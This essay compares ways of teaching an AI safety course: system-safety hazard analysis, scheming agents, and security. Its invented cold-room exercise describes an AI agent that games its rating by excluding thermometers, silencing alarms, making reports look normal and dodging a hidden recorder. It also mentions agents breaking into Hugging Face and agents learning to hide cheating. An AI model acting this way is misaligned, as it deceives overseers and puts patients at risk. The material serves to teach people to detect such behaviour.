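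Defenders of system safety think that AI developers have yet to learn what other industries found out through accidents. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes seven lessons from one of Leveson's books and applies them to AI:

1. Reliable components do not make a system safe, so engineers should look for hazards in the whole system.
2. A chain of events is too narrow an explanation of an accident. Engineers should decide which constraints people and machines must respect, and who enforces them.
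3. A low probability of failure guarantees nothing. Engineers should write down what a controller must achieve, what it can change, what it can observe, and how it represents the process it controls.
4. Operators make errors because of the conditions they work in, so engineers should change the conditions.
5. Software can run exactly as specified and still be dangerous, because the specification may be wrong.
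6. Systems drift towards higher risk, so organisations need audits, investigations and ways to report problems.
7. Blame gets in the way of learning why an accident happened.

The fourth lesson applies to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. The test driver had been looking at her phone, and most press coverage focused on her. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of test drivers, and its failure to address the complacency that automation encourages. Students who learned only about the car's vision system would miss most of this.

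*Unsafe at any AUC* would move a course further towards management. It lists six lessons that AI companies have not learned from past disasters: organisations misjudge risk, reward growth over safety, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. Its example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, where a test by risk staff showed that higher interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing an assumption in the model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

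The article also rejects questions about risk "from AI" itself, especially when they distract from how real systems cause harm. It appeared in July 2026, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, so it could hardly have taken the incident into account. Its defenders could still cite the incident as support, because OpenAI's test set-up and slow response both contributed to it.

Defenders have some evidence that hazard analysis works for AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Defenders also doubt that intelligent opponents need separate treatment. In her teaching slides, Leveson (2019) counts intentional losses as part of safety. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, use systems methods to protect an AI data centre from a hostile state,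 starting with goals and losses before threats. However, they do not treat the AI inside the data centre as the opponent.

Dobbe, who restated his case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls it naive to think that engineers can apply the old methods to AI in a straightforward way. *Unsafe at any AUC* leaves open whether Leveson's accident model will work for systems that developers train on examples instead of programming step by step.

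### Give scheming a large share

In *Call for suggestions*, posted in July 2025, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked what he should cover in a new AI safety course at Harvard. An employee of Redwood Research, who acknowledged that working there was a source of bias, recommended that scheming and possible countermeasures make up "a reasonably large fraction of the content". An AI schemes when it appears to cooperate while secretly pursuing goals its overseers would reject. The suggested topics were why schemers would be dangerous, how to prevent a single disastrous act, and how to prevent many smaller harmful acts, such as sabotaging research. The employee admitted that there were no great resources yet on the last topic.

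The case for this emphasis is that scheming could undermine whatever else students learn. An engineer who misjudges an ordinary hazard can usually learn from tests and near misses, but a scheming system would try to make both look reassuring. Engineers also have little experience with scheming systems, so students are unlikely to learn about them at work.

Barak's course gave the topic less room. The timetable in *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) has 13 lectures. Only one, or about 8%, covers scheming, reward hacking and deception, and another covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and security. The scheming lecture was well chosen, though. Its planned experiment was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead to lying and scheming. Almost nine months later, agents with impossible tasks broke into Hugging Face.

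In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak called the course a "tasting menu" and acknowledged that many of its topics deserved their own courses. His head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, reported in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course* that students wanted more time to question guest speakers and more encouragement to challenge contested claims. A course that spends several weeks on scheming should heed this feedback and teach the objections too, because experts disagree about how likely scheming is.

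### Require a security course

Other teachers might leave intelligent opponents to security engineers, who have long dealt with them. Nobody seems to have published such a syllabus, but it should be simple to arrange, because most universities with an engineering faculty probably teach security already. The safety course could then stay almost as it is, with one session on applying security methods to AI agents.

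This option is the least work for the safety teacher and the most for students, who have to take a second course. Students also have to recognise a security problem when nobody calls it one, which the computing students in the previous section often failed to do. Supporters would reply that the extra session is meant to help students make this connection, and that a safety engineer with one lecture on deception would know far less about opponents than one who had spent a term defending systems against them.

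### The same twelve weeks, divided three ways

The table shows how many weeks each side might give to each topic in an invented twelve-week course that meets for three hours a week, as Harvard's did. It is an illustration and does not come from any of these people.

| Topic | Starting course | System safety | Misaligned agents | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How AI systems work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
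| Hazard analysis | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Organisational causes of accidents | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Testing and monitoring models | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Agents that deceive or seek power | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Human attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, now on applying security methods to agents |
| Required outside the course | None | None | None | A twelve-week security course |

Defenders of system safety would add nine hours on hazards and organisations. They would cut six hours from model testing, which they regard as checking components, and drop the separate week on agents. They would cover a misbehaving agent as one of the cases in the weeks on hazard analysis.

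People worried about misaligned agents would also add nine hours, all on that subject, and cut three hours each from hazard analysis, organisational causes and testing. Supporters of a security course would cut only the introduction to human attackers, but their students would spend another 36 hours in class.

### A smaller change

The critics' narrower complaint is that students seldom combine hazard analysis with what they learn about deceptive agents. A teacher could address this without choosing any of these timetables. The smallest sufficient change would be to explain each method's assumptions about intent when teaching it, and to have students repeat one hazard analysis with a component that pursues its own goal.

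The first part takes a few minutes per method.

| Method | What to tell students about intent |
|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis | The usual questions concern components that stop doing their job. Ask separately about one that does something else well. |
| Fault tree analysis | The diagram can include deliberate acts. The probabilities hold only if causes do not respond to the safeguards. |
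| Hazard and operability study | The method takes clear design intent for granted and does not expect anyone to work against it. |
| STPA | The method allows for deliberate causes, but the analyst has to think of them. |
| FRAM | People and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. |
| Accident investigation | People usually acted in good faith on the information they had. |

The entry on FRAM also needs to warn that the method assumes technology's performance varies little, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues had to drop for their coding agent. The assumption of good faith in accident investigation comes from *Unsafe at any AUC*. It makes sense with a tired nurse or pilot, but investigators have no similar reason to assume good faith of an AI agent.

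### One cold room, analysed twice

The second part could use a system small enough to fit on one page. The following example is invented.

A regional store keeps vaccines in a cold room at 2 to 8 °C. An AI agent controls the cooling and the fans, and writes a daily report. It reads four thermometers and can exclude any that it considers faulty. An alarm sounds if the average reading of the remaining thermometers rises above 8 °C. A duty manager can take over the cooling or withhold a batch. The store rates the agent on its electricity costs and the number of alarms.

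**First pass.** Students assume that the agent is trying to keep the vaccines cold but may fail or make mistakes. They answer four questions.

1. What loss does the store most want to avoid, and what state of the store could lead to it?
2. Who or what controls the cold room, and what feedback do they receive?
3. How could each command be unsafe if it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time?
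4. What ordinary faults, mistakes or working conditions could explain each unsafe command?

In a good answer, the loss is that patients receive vaccine that no longer protects them, and the hazard is that vaccine that has become too warm is still available for release. "Thermometer failure" would be a poor answer because it is only a possible cause.

The answer should also contain at least one complete scenario. Suppose the thermometers read 6, 7, 8 and 15 °C, and the alarm sounds because the average is 9 °C. The fourth thermometer has given false readings before, so the agent excludes it, the average falls to 7 °C, and the alarm stops. But this time the door seal has torn, and the vaccine in that corner really is at 15 °C. The student might add that the manager covers three sites at night and that the store postponed replacing the seal to save money. A reasonable remedy is a second thermometer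 in each corner, so the agent can recognise a false reading.

In the second pass, the diagram and the commands stay the same. Students now assume that the agent does whatever reduces electricity costs and alarms, understands the diagram, and looks for another way when somebody blocks it. They answer five more questions.

1. How could the agent improve its rating without keeping the vaccines cold?
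2. Which of the signals that people rely on can it alter, withhold or predict?
3. Which remedies from the first pass still work, and could one action defeat several safeguards?
4. What would the agent try after somebody closed its best route?
5. What evidence would distinguish this behaviour from an ordinary fault?

A student who answers well will notice that the dangerous command is the same as before. The agent excludes the fourth thermometer to silence the alarm and save electricity. The second thermometer no longer helps, because the agent already knows that the corner is warm. Excluding the fourth thermometer lowers the average, stops the alarm and makes the daily report look normal, so safeguards that seemed separate fail together.

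The student might therefore stop the agent from excluding thermometers and connect the alarm to a separate recorder that the agent cannot read or change. But the agent would still control the fans. It could learn from the alarms roughly where the recorder is, and blow cold air there while the rest of the room warms up. A better safeguard would be an indicator on each box that changes colour if the vaccine gets too warm, which staff would check before releasing the box. The store should also stop rewarding the agent for a lack of alarms.

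For the last question, the student could look at which thermometers the agent excludes. It should exclude those that read too cold as well as too warm if it is only making mistakes, but mostly warm ones if it is doing so to improve its rating. This evidence isn't conclusive, because thermometers near the door might really fail more often and read too warm when they do. The student should suggest testing the excluded thermometers by hand, or changing how the store rates the agent and seeing whether the pattern changes.

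A student who writes only "the agent might lie" earns little credit. The student also has to say which signal would be false, who would rely on it, and what the agent would gain.

The second pass has partial precedents. A talk from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) pairs STPA-Sec with red teaming, although the attacks it lists target the AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) come closer in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*. They leave alignment out of scope, but in one of their sample scenarios, an AI system has goals its designer did not intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals.

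The exercise has to be small because STPA is hard for beginners. *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (2018) describes a pilot study that offered six master's students four hours of training. A full STPA report was still too complicated for them, and one student who had missed the training did not finish. After similar training, 90 minutes for each pass seems a reasonable guess. Since the course would include one hazard analysis anyway, the exercise would add only the second pass and about half an hour on assumptions, or two hours out of 36.

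Students may also play the opponent half-heartedly. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or other participants saw it as a formality. To avoid this, groups could try to get past each other's safeguards, as in the reference-monitor assignments, and earn marks for succeeding.

### Less time for common accidents

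Defenders of system safety would object most to losing hours on organisational causes, because AI systems already do harm without opposing anyone. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a model that helped decide which American patients received extra care, using the cost of their past treatment to measure how ill they were. Because Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias.

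Those who would teach more about agents can reply that they could use the example too, because cost was a poor measure of illness and an agent rewarded for a poor measure may learn to exploit it. They might add that rare accidents can deserve many teaching hours if they are severe enough. Defenders can answer that students will not recognise a poor measure unless they have studied how organisations choose one.

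### Too much suspicion

Students who practise looking for hidden motives may start to see them where there are none. Suppose an agent was working around a safeguard in five of 100 incidents. A student recognises four of the five but also suspects 19 of the other 95. Of the student's 23 suspicions, 19 are wrong.

How much this matters depends on what the student does next. If each suspicion leads only to a check of the excluded thermometers, 19 unnecessary checks may be worth doing to catch four real cases. But if the student stops looking for a torn door seal, the store is worse off. Dobbe's seventh lesson adds another danger, that staff may stop reporting problems when investigators treat every incident as somebody's plot.

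People worried about agents can reply that suspecting a program does not mean blaming a person. Investigators could assume the duty manager acted in good faith and still ask what the agent stood to gain. But punishment can backfire with agents too. If developers penalise an agent whenever it admits to cheating, training may teach the agent to stop admitting it.

Supporters of a security course would say that it teaches students to treat an alert as something to investigate. Good courses probably do, but the last question of the second pass has the same purpose.

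### Material that dates quickly

Teaching material about AI agents can go out of date within a term, whereas a teacher can use the same account of Chernobyl for decades. *Template Session Plans* (2024), written for a course on AI alignment, recommended the June 2024 version to nearly everyone not already strictly following the March one. It also told discussion leaders to wait until just before each session to copy the activities, because the organisers often improved them during the course.

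Defenders of system safety see this as a reason to teach principles that have lasted. Security teachers can make much the same case for the Byzantine generals problem, which dates from 1982. Those who want more teaching on scheming can reply that experiments go out of date faster than the reasons an agent might have for hiding something, and that a course on a fast-changing technology has to change with it. A teacher could probably use the cold-room exercise for years because it doesn't mention a specific AI model, but the answer about what the agent would try next may need revising as agents become more capable.
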